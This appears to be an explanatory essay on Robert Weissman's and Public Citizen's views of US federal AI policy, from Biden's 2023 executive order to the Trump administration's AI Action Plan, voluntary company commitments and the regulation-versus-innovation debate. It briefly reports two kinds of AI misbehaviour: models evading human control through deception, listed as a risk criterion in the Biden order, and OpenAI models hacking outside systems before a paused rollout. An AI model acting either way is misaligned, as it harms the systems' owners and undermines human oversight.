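# Robert Weissman on US federal AI policy, from the Biden executive order to the AI Action Plan

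## Weissman, Public Citizen and the three federal decisions

Robert Weissman is co-president, with Lisa Gilbert, of Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group. He was its president in 2023 and had become co-president by January 2025. Between October 2023 and July 2025 he commented publicly on three federal decisions about artificial intelligence (AI): President Joe Biden's executive order, President Donald Trump's cancellation of that order, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He argues for binding rules on AI companies that a regulator or a court can enforce, and he rejects the view that such rules hold back innovation.

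In 2023 Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, to ban political deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) from election advertisements. That September it published a report on the dangers of human-like AI, with recommendations for regulating generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. The group listed this work in *Biden's New Executive Order Is a Commendable First Step In Regulating AI*, the release that carried Weissman's response to the order.

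### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a president's written instruction, usually to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them, but the practice goes back to George Washington, who asked the heads of the executive departments for "a clear account" of their affairs. Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), a Congressional Research Service primer, that an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution grants the president or that Congress has delegated. Presidents can make major changes this way, as Harry Truman did in 1948 when he barred racial discrimination in the armed forces. Courts can review an order that seems to exceed the president's authority.

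The next president can generally cancel any of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes how this happened to a minor labor rule. George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in January 2009, each within weeks of taking office.

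Regulations are harder to undo. Congress often authorizes an agency to write rules that have the force of law, and the Administrative Procedure Act sets the procedure. The agency must generally publish its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and let the public comment before it issues the final rule, and it must repeat this process to change the rule later, according to Bowers and Sheffner's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (2021). Anyone who believes that the agency broke the procedure can go to court, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), though the Act exempts some rules from public comment. A president who dislikes a regulation can therefore tell an agency to start repealing it, but usually cannot repeal it by order alone. A statute is even harder to undo, since only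 Congress can repeal it, either with the president's signature or with enough votes to override a veto.

### The Biden order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register text, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), opens with eight principles covering safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Most of the remaining text assigns tasks to federal departments, with deadlines from 30 days to well over a year.

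Much of the assigned work was guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards, had 270 days to write guidelines for building AI safely and for red-teaming, which is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. A company would not break any law merely by ignoring these guidelines. The housing department had 180 days to explain how tenant-screening software could violate fair housing and credit reporting law. The Labor Department was to write best practices for employers, and the Commerce Department was to report on ways to label and detect AI-made content.

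Biden could go further where the government itself used AI or provided funding. He told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. These included, where appropriate, notice that an agency was using AI and human review of adverse decisions. He also told agencies that fund life-science research to require grantees to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. To promote AI development, the order called for a pilot program to give researchers shared computing power and data, at least four new AI research institutes, and faster visa processing for foreign specialists.

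Biden had less control over the independent regulatory agencies, which Congress set up to work at some distance from the president. The order's definition of "agency" excludes them. Where they come up, as in the section on consumers, patients, passengers and students, Biden only "encouraged" them to consider acting. He asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to consider using its existing powers, including its power to make rules. Under a standard clause at the end, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States.

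The provision that affected AI companies most directly was a reporting requirement. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to impose it within 90 days on companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) that work across many kinds of task and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's examples were helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Models that met these criteria were covered even if they had safeguards against misuse.

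Such a company had to give the government three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

- its current and planned training activities, and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters in their final, trained form), and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

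Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (basic computer calculations), or more than 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. Anyone who owned or acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total capacity. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in about eleven and a half days and the biological one in under seventeen minutes. Real training runs take longer because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum. Scientific American expected the duty to apply to the next version of GPT, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, and called it a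 first, though limited, step toward mandatory transparency.

Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) described a duty to share safety-test results before a model's public release, but the section required only reports "on an ongoing basis". It did not require companies to wait for federal approval or their models to pass a test. Until NIST issued its guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of certain tests they had already chosen to run, such as tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain.

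Biden based all this on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that presidents have used mostly in wartime, and early in the COVID-19 pandemic to increase the domestic supply of N95 masks. The power the Act delegates to the president allowed an executive order to bind private firms. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, argued that it was the wrong law because Congress had confined the Act to national defense, earlier presidents had used it for shortages of physical goods, and Biden was turning it into a general power to regulate AI. That argument would be strong against an AI licensing scheme based on the Act, but it is weaker against a demand for information about models that Biden defined by their danger to security. His definition also includes economic and public health risks, however, which stretches the meaning of "national defense" somewhat.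 Trump revoked the order before any court settled the question.

### The revocation and Executive Order 14179

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, fulfilling a campaign promise, as Frazier noted in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (2025). In the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), he cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. The AI order was fifty-ninth on the list, between one on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions connected with the West Bank. In the preamble he complained of diversity programs, open borders and climate regulation, but gave no specific reason for dropping the AI order.

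The revocation affected developers immediately. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported a halt to the main safety and transparency requirements, including the duty to share test results. The revocation did not undo work that agencies had already completed under the Biden order. Trump instructed two White House policy directors to review everything the government had done under the 78 cancelled documents and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. Weissman's four-sentence response, in Public Citizen's *Trump Revokes Biden’s EO on AI, Increasing Risk to Americans*, attributes the decision to a wish for higher profits.

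Trump's AI policy followed three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). Its stated aim is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump ordered a second review of actions taken under the Biden order, this time telling agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The qualification reflects the fact that an agency could not simply delete a formal rule it had made on Biden's instructions. Trump therefore told agencies to grant every available exemption while a repeal was under way. OMB had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

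Executive Order 14179 mainly called for an AI action plan and set no new duties for AI companies. Trump gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to submit the plan.

### The Action Plan

The administration published "America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July. The White House counts more than 90 federal policy actions in the plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *White House Issues AI Action Plan*. The White House's outline, *America's AI Action Plan*, groups them under thirty headings in three "pillars".

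Half of the headings belong to the first pillar, on innovation, which starts with deregulation. In the full text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, the administration proposes to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, to revise or repeal rules that do so unnecessarily, and to weigh a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funds. It also wants to review FTC investigations begun under Biden, in case they rest on theories of liability that burden AI innovation. NIST is to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk guidance, and the government is to buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Beyond deregulation, the administration recommends support for openly downloadable models, retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and research into why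 AI systems produce the outputs they do.

The second pillar covers infrastructure. The administration argues that AI needs far more electricity than the country now generates and that environmental permitting makes it almost impossible to build fast enough. It recommends lighter environmental review for data centers, federal land for them and their power plants, a stronger electric grid, more domestic chip manufacturing, and training for electricians and other trades.

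The third pillar concerns global influence. The administration wants to export American AI as a complete package, from chips and models to applications and standards, to countries that join an American-led alliance. It would also tighten export controls on advanced chips and counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI rules. The pillar includes short sections on biosecurity and the national security risks of the most advanced models.

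The Action Plan has less legal force than either president's executive orders. It gives federal agencies "recommended policy actions", most of which name a lead agency but no deadline. The government has to carry them out through other instruments, such as a new procurement rule, a changed permit or a funding decision. Trump issued some of these instruments with the plan. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists three accompanying executive orders, on data center permits, AI exports and ideological bias in the models that the government buys.

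Public Citizen's *Trump’s AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People* wrongly states in its opening paragraph that the plan revokes the Biden order. Trump had revoked it six months earlier, and the administration mentions this in the plan as a step already taken. The error is not in Weissman's quoted remarks, which are one of three statements in the release. J.B. Branch, the group's Big Tech accountability advocate, made the points about household electricity bills and pressure on the states. Gilbert attacked the expansion of data centers, and since she refers throughout to "the EO", she probably had the permitting order in mind.

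### Dates and verdicts

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the Biden order. Weissman, for Public Citizen, calls it "a vital step" but "only a first step".
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes it. In the Public Citizen response, Weissman calls this "a giant handout" to Trump's friends in the technology industry.
- 23 July 2025: The Trump administration publishes the Action Plan. Weissman's verdict in the Public Citizen release is that it was "written by Big Tech".

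## Binding rules or voluntary commitments

Weissman argued for binding rules almost six months before the Biden order. On 4 May 2023 the White House hosted the chief executives of Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to promote its plan for responsible AI development. In Public Citizen's *White House Action to Rein In AI a Good First Step*, Weissman called the day's announcement "a useful step forward" but also asked for legislation.

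### The argument of May 2023

Weissman wrote that Big Tech companies "need to be saved from themselves". In his account, the companies and their top developers "are well aware of the risks posed by generative AI" but carry on because they are in a "competitive arms race" and each believes it cannot slow down. He did not spell out why, but a familiar explanation from economics is that a company that holds a product back for more testing loses ground to rivals that do not, so even a cautious company keeps pace. By this reasoning, no company can end the race alone, so the government has to step in.

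By this argument, even honest companies will break promises that would put them behind competitors, though they may keep promises that require little of them.

Companies' own statements support the claim that they know the risks. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus for a public share sale (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The claim that no company can slow down alone is less secure. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company sometimes chose not to train a model at all (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). But OpenAI halted the rollout only after its models had hacked outside systems, and a pause under that kind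 of public pressure is little evidence of how a company would act in normal times.

Public Citizen's position also contains a tension. Companies trapped in a race should welcome a rule that slows all of them equally, yet Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accuses OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others of warning about AI while fighting to weaken or block safeguards. Weissman's explanation of the revocation in 2025, that the industry wanted higher profits, fits that accusation better than his account of 2023 does. Either explanation is a reason for binding rules, but Congress could expect more help from the industry in writing them if his account of 2023 is right.

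One of the two remedies Weissman proposed in May 2023 was a law to make the principles of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights enforceable. The Blueprint, which the White House had published in October 2022, had no legal force. It covers safe systems, discrimination, privacy, notice that a system is in use, and access to a human alternative. Weissman welcomed the companies' promise to evaluate publicly how well they followed these principles, but he wanted a legal duty to back it. Congress would have had to turn broad principles into duties precise enough for a court to apply, and he did not say how.

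The other remedy was a moratorium on deploying new generative AI until there was "a robust regulatory framework" for its risks. Public Citizen had called for a pause the month before, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. An open letter in late March, signed by more than 27,000 people, had also urged AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Weissman wanted Congress to impose the pause by law, and to stop deployment rather than training. That would have kept new products away from consumers and reduced the incentive to race, but companies could have gone on training larger models in private. He gave no end date and did not define an adequate framework. Congress did not pass a moratorium. A ban on these terms could have lasted for years, since in September 2026 the White House was still treating AI legislation as a matter for the future.

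### The Biden order as a first step

Weissman responded to the Biden order on 30 October 2023 without repeating the call for a moratorium. In the Public Citizen release, he said he was pleased to see protection against "algorithmic racism", labels on AI-generated content, safety testing by companies, and attention to monopolies. He also said the government can set standards for the industry through what it buys, which he called "an important policy lever".

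Weissman considered Biden's order "only a first step" because he saw White House measures as "no substitute for agency regulation and legislative action". He wanted agencies and Congress to "take the baton" rather than let "a handful of corporations" decide the public's future. Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, which supported Weissman's view that executive orders are fragile. Third Way (2026), a center-left think tank, has since complained that presidents have created and removed the guardrails for advanced models several times since 2023, "simply by the stroke of a pen".

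Weissman, though, gave the order too much credit on testing and labeling. He praised "affirmative duties on companies to test the safety of their products", but the order contained no general duty to test. The closest provision was the reporting requirement for the most powerful models, which at first covered only certain tests that developers had already chosen to run. The order did not require a company selling hiring software, for example, to test it. Weissman also saw "requirements" for labeling AI-generated content, but the order did not oblige companies to label anything. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector.

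Weissman wrote on the day of the signing and said Public Citizen still had to review the details. The order left agencies and Congress even more to do than he supposed, so his mistake does not weaken his wider argument.

### The case for voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. On 21 July 2023, between Weissman's two statements, the White House announced eight such commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to:

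- test models for dangers before release;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who find vulnerabilities;
- develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated content;
- report publicly what their models can and cannot do;
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- apply AI to major social problems.

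Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, points out that the White House did not explain how it would hold the companies to account. Weissman does not appear to have commented publicly on the July 2023 commitments. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC took a position close to his, asking Congress and regulators for "meaningful, enforceable guardrails".

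Supporters of the commitments stressed speed. In a 2023 statement for ITIF, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar argued that governments can create and refine "soft law" much faster than statutes or regulations. Events that year support their argument, since the White House obtained the commitments eleven weeks after the May meeting and changed their scope within another two months. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so it also applied to companies behind the leaders.

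Many supporters saw the commitments as preparation for law. The Biden administration meant them as an immediate measure while it pressed Congress for legislation, according to an Associated Press report on PBS. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a defense and security think tank, called them a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations", in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Weissman would have had little objection to that view.

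Nonnecke (2023) warned in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* that companies could challenge a law that forced them to disclose data and models. A court had struck down a Maryland law that made online platforms publish information about political advertisements, ruling that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. Companies that volunteer information cannot make that claim. The risk of such a challenge is a serious difficulty for laws that require publication, but probably a smaller one for a duty to run tests or to report confidentially to a regulator.

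The strongest answer to Weissman, however, is that a voluntary promise may be enforceable. The legal commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) explains that the FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, including by breaking promises made in a blog post or at a public event. The agency considers the "net impression" that a statement leaves on a reasonable consumer, so vague wording is not a complete defense. It has brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow the former US-EU programs for transferring personal data. States have nearly the same powers. Nonnecke adds that the testing and reporting that companies promised in July would produce documents that the FTC could use as evidence.

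The FTC can hold a company only to what the company chose to promise. The commentary concedes that the July commitments contain a good deal of "wiggle room", partly describe what the companies already did, and are no substitute for legislation. The FTC must also find out that a company has broken a promise and be willing to bring a case. The Action Plan's proposal to review FTC investigations begun under Biden shows how far that willingness can depend on who is president. If the agency regularly enforced such promises, companies would have a reason to promise less, but they could not avoid a statutory duty that way.

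### How far companies kept the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for evidence in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

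The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%; Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because no company scored above two-thirds, so the average cannot exceed 21%.

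Results varied greatly from one promise to another:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the listed kinds of risk | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

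This partly fits Weissman's account of competition. Every company described its model's capabilities, which is also good advertising, and far fewer showed that they had done the more demanding work. But no company earned the point for teaching the public about AI, even though doing so would hardly put a company behind its competitors. Vague wording and the lack of checking probably matter as much as competition does.

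A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scores zero on security may have good security that it prefers not to describe. Other features of the scoring raise the average. Companies that made no audio or image models still received full marks for watermarking, and without the watermarking indicators the average would drop to just under half. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct conflicted with it.

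The scores also cannot show what the commitments achieved, since some companies would have done these things anyway. Wang and colleagues say there is still little evidence on how voluntary and mandatory AI policies compare. Their findings show that compliance was uneven and hard for outsiders to verify, which supports Weissman's distrust of promises, but they do not establish that a binding rule would have produced better security. Awkwardly for both sides, the voluntary commitments outlasted the Biden order because Trump's revocation did not cover them.

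### Voluntary model testing in 2026

Trump added a voluntary scheme of his own on 2 June 2026. His executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" access to advanced models before release, so that they can find and fix software vulnerabilities. It expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). Skadden, also a law firm, describes the order as a continuation of Biden's 2023 approach with more weight on cybersecurity (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

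Even voluntary review met resistance. The White House had planned to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, as Frazier and Rozenshtein recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning, reportedly to pass on an industry worry that voluntary review could become licensing in practice. The final order cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The opponents objected to voluntary measures because they accepted that such measures can lead to binding ones. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded from the cancellation that voluntary measures were the "ceiling" of the administration's policy rather than its floor.

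Trump explained the postponement by saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. This is Weissman's argument about competition applied to countries, but it leads to the opposite conclusion. A US law can stop American companies from racing one another, but it cannot bind their Chinese rivals. Weissman did not address foreign competition in his May 2023 statement, and this omission is the largest gap in his argument.

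### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, monitor them internally, hire an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It carries no penalty, and Walker (2026), in *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord*, calls it unenforceable. The text leaves room for legislation: "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

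The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

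The pledges remain voluntary, and no date binds the auditors to finish their work.

These terms improve on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but not whether it has kept a promise to "prioritize" research. The FTC would also find it easier to prove that a company had lied about hiring an auditor. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the findings go to its own board. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments let the public verify what companies do, for instance through a published report after six months. Without a similar provision, outsiders will know that an audit took place but not what the auditor found.

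Weissman does not appear to have commented publicly on the June order or the accord. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made an argument much like Weissman's from 2023. He told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks required legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics that are driving unsafe decision-making". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including in safety.

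Turning the accord into a statute would not necessarily satisfy Weissman either. The White House published a legislative framework for AI that would limit the states' power to set their own rules. In Public Citizen's *Trump Releases ‘Disgraceful’ AI Framework to Serve Big Tech*, he described it as a framework "to protect Big Tech at the expense of everyday Americans". A binding federal law can still leave companies with fewer duties than before if it displaces stricter state laws.

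## Does regulation slow innovation?

In May 2024, when four senators from both parties published a roadmap for AI policy, Weissman gave his fullest answer to the objection that binding rules would stop companies from building useful AI. In Public Citizen's *Senate AI Roadmap Identifies Critical Threats. Now, Congress Must Act*, he complained that the senators endorsed few specific bills, but he agreed with them that privacy protection, safety and the removal of racial bias help innovation. He called the choice between innovation and regulation "a false dichotomy" and wrote that the real choice was "what kind of innovation and, most pointedly, innovation for whom".

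When Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, Weissman said that Biden had wanted to make AI "not just safer, but better", and again argued that "smart regulation and public-minded investments" promote innovation. In July he said that regulation "facilitates innovation" by helping to direct AI toward social good, and that the Action Plan would lead to "a weaker AI landscape".

These statements combine the claim that rules change what companies build with the claim that rules lead to more, or at least better, innovation overall. The first can be true even if the second is false, because a rule might improve what companies build and still slow them down. The January statement also credits regulation and public investment together, but Biden's pilot program to share computing power with researchers could have helped innovation even if his reporting requirement did not.

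Weissman also said in January that the "tech libertarian extremists" around Trump wanted to end AI regulation to raise profits, and in July that Big Tech had written the plan. These accusations about motive need separate evidence, because a company that lobbies for selfish reasons may still be right that a rule is wasteful.

### The case for deregulation

The White House accused Biden of imposing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle private innovation and threaten American leadership in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), a fact sheet on the January order that called for the Action Plan. The fact sheet did not name a product that Biden's order had delayed or a company that it had held back. Six months later, in the Action Plan, the White House wrote that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This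 charge is more defensible because most of the order consisted of instructions to federal agencies.

The administration's main reason for urgency is competition with other countries, above all China. It argues in the plan that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. If so, even a short delay could do lasting harm. The plan also quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more customers than a start-up can. Weissman has particular reason to take this warning seriously, because he regards the concentration of corporate power as one of the main dangers of AI.

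Free-market groups welcomed the plan. In *AFP Applauds White House Directive on AI* (2025), Brent Gardner of Americans for Prosperity said the plan corrected four years of efforts to "centrally control AI development". The group asked Congress to write the plan's measures into law. Gardner exaggerates how much control Biden's policy imposed, since it relied largely on guidance and promises.

In the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *TPA Celebrates the Introduction of the White House AI Plan* (2025), Juan Londoño praised the plan's "light-touch approach" but objected to its proposals for federal spending on AI. He argued that such spending usually crowds out private innovation, and that the internet had flourished without heavy subsidies. But the internet grew out of a network that the Defense Department paid for, so its history supports Weissman's point about public investment as well as Londoño's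 about light regulation.

### What the evidence shows

Public Citizen's main evidence that regulation does no harm is the high valuations of AI companies. J.B. Branch, not Weissman, made this argument in *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* (2025), Public Citizen's statement to a Senate subcommittee. He listed valuations of over $500 billion for OpenAI, $360 billion for Palantir, $183 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for Perplexity, and concluded that regulation "has not been a barrier to growth".

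The figures show that rapid growth and some regulation can coexist, but not that the rules helped or that the companies would have grown no faster without them. Most of the state laws that Branch cited deal with deepfakes, cloned voices and mental health chatbots, and have little effect on training large models. In Public Citizen's *Comment on OSTP's Request for Information* (2025), he told the White House that the country had no federal AI governance structures to protect the public. A supporter of deregulation would also predict high valuations under such light regulation. Valuations reflect the profits that investors expect, so they do little to answer Weissman's question about whom innovation serves.

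Branch also argued that public distrust, not regulation, holds innovation back. He cited a Pew survey in which 62% of US adults lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and 59% doubted that industry would develop it responsibly. The survey does not show that this distrust reduces the use of AI. People who doubt the government's ability to regulate AI may not find new rules reassuring.

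However, the administration partly agrees with Branch. The Action Plan says that the limited and slow adoption of AI, especially in large organizations, may now be a bigger obstacle than the technology itself. It blames distrust or poor understanding of AI, complex regulation, and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". The first and third causes are close to Public Citizen's diagnosis. The administration proposes having NIST help develop national standards and letting companies try out AI tools in regulatory "sandboxes" supervised by agencies.

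Economists have found mixed effects of regulation on innovation in other fields. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde made the best-known case for Weissman's side in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995). They argued that well-designed pollution rules push firms to find improvements that can offset the cost of compliance. In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016), Calel and Dechezleprêtre compared companies covered by the European Union's carbon market with similar companies outside it. They estimated that the market raised low-carbon patenting by covered companies by as much as 10% without reducing their other patenting. This is good evidence that government policy can steer innovation, although a carbon price leaves companies more freedom than most AI rules would.

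Other studies found that regulation substantially reduced innovation. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied French labor rules, many of which apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Firms just below that size innovated less, apparently because growth would have brought them under the rules. The economists estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by more than 5%.

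*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines a case closer to AI. It compares Google's app store before and after the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by half. The economists concluded that consumers lost useful products, but they did not put a value on the privacy consumers gained.

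Weissman's claim that rules can steer innovation is therefore well supported, but his suggestion that regulation generally promotes it is much weaker. The burden depends heavily on the rule. A ban on fake videos of election candidates removes a narrow use of AI, while a duty to audit every high-risk system would impose costs on many developers, some of them small. The phrase "smart regulation" allows for this difference, but in these three statements Weissman does not explain how to tell a smart rule from a bad one.

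### Who wrote the Action Plan

The claim that Big Tech wrote the plan is easier to check, because the administration asked for public comments first and several companies published theirs. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, by Dinesh, a Georgetown University student, compares the plan in detail with submissions from seven AI companies. The table below also draws on OpenAI's submission (2025) and on reporting by Tech Brew (2025).

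| Request | Companies | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt some data center projects from full environmental review | OpenAI | Recommended |
| Create a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centers | Meta | Agencies to explore it |
| Support openly downloadable models | Meta | Recommended |
| Improve federal testing of models for security risks | Amazon, Anthropic | Recommended |
| Override state AI laws | Amazon, Google, OpenAI | No preemption, but pressure through funding |
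| Loosen export controls | Google, Meta, OpenAI | Tighter controls |
| Protect training on copyrighted material | Google, OpenAI | Not mentioned |

The water permit is the most revealing match between the plan and the industry's requests, because such a technical proposal probably reached the plan through the industry. Meta and the Data Center Coalition, a lobbying group that includes Amazon and Google, specifically requested it, as a WIRED reporter explained in WPSU's *AI data center boom*.

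Dinesh sometimes infers too much from similar wording. He argues that the matches cannot be coincidence because federal law requires agencies to consider public comments, but that duty applies to formal rules, and the plan is only advisory. He also credits Meta with the section on open models because, he says, no other leading company discussed them, but OpenAI wrote that the country needs both open and closed models.

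Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* concluded that the companies got nearly everything they wanted except copyright exemptions. This conclusion overlooks export controls and treats the companies as more united than they were. Anthropic, for example, asked the government to preserve NIST's AI Safety Institute, which officials were reportedly preparing to cut.

Some of the plan came from the administration itself. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, covers the 755 comments from organizations, out of about 10,000 in total. Few of these organizations made "woke AI" a priority, but the administration did. Its rule against ideological bias is a new condition on companies that sell to the government. The analysis also found that many organizations, including some that supported faster development, wanted guardrails for high-risk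 uses of AI. The administration left out both these guardrails and a federal privacy law. Industry therefore got more of what it wanted than consumer advocates did, though it didn't get everything.

The AI Action Plan's main drafter was Dean Ball, a White House adviser who had earlier worked at the Mercatus Center, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dean Woodley Ball*. No technology company literally wrote it. Ball announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI to lead a policy team, as Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* reported. The move shows that he and the company had similar outlooks, but it came almost a year after the plan was published and is not evidence that OpenAI controlled the text.

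Weissman later pointed to money as well. In Public Citizen's *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies’ Christmas Wish*, he noted that a major technology investor was serving as Trump's "AI czar", a reference to David Sacks, and wrote that Big Tech had spent at least $1.1 billion on campaign contributions and lobbying during and since the last election cycle. That total covers far more than AI policy. Dinesh found that eight leading companies reported lobbying on 401 bills and resolutions in 2024, counting a bill once for each company, and that only 84 mentioned AI, algorithms or deepfakes in their titles.

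*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence cited in public comments on AI rules, also complicates the claim of capture by a whole industry. It locates the risk in a small set of organizations that repeatedly introduce their own research. But the study covers only cited evidence, and companies can also influence policy through donations and private meetings. Weissman's description of the AI Action Plan is a slogan, and a fair description would be that the plan was written with a great deal of help from Big Tech.

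### State laws and a national standard

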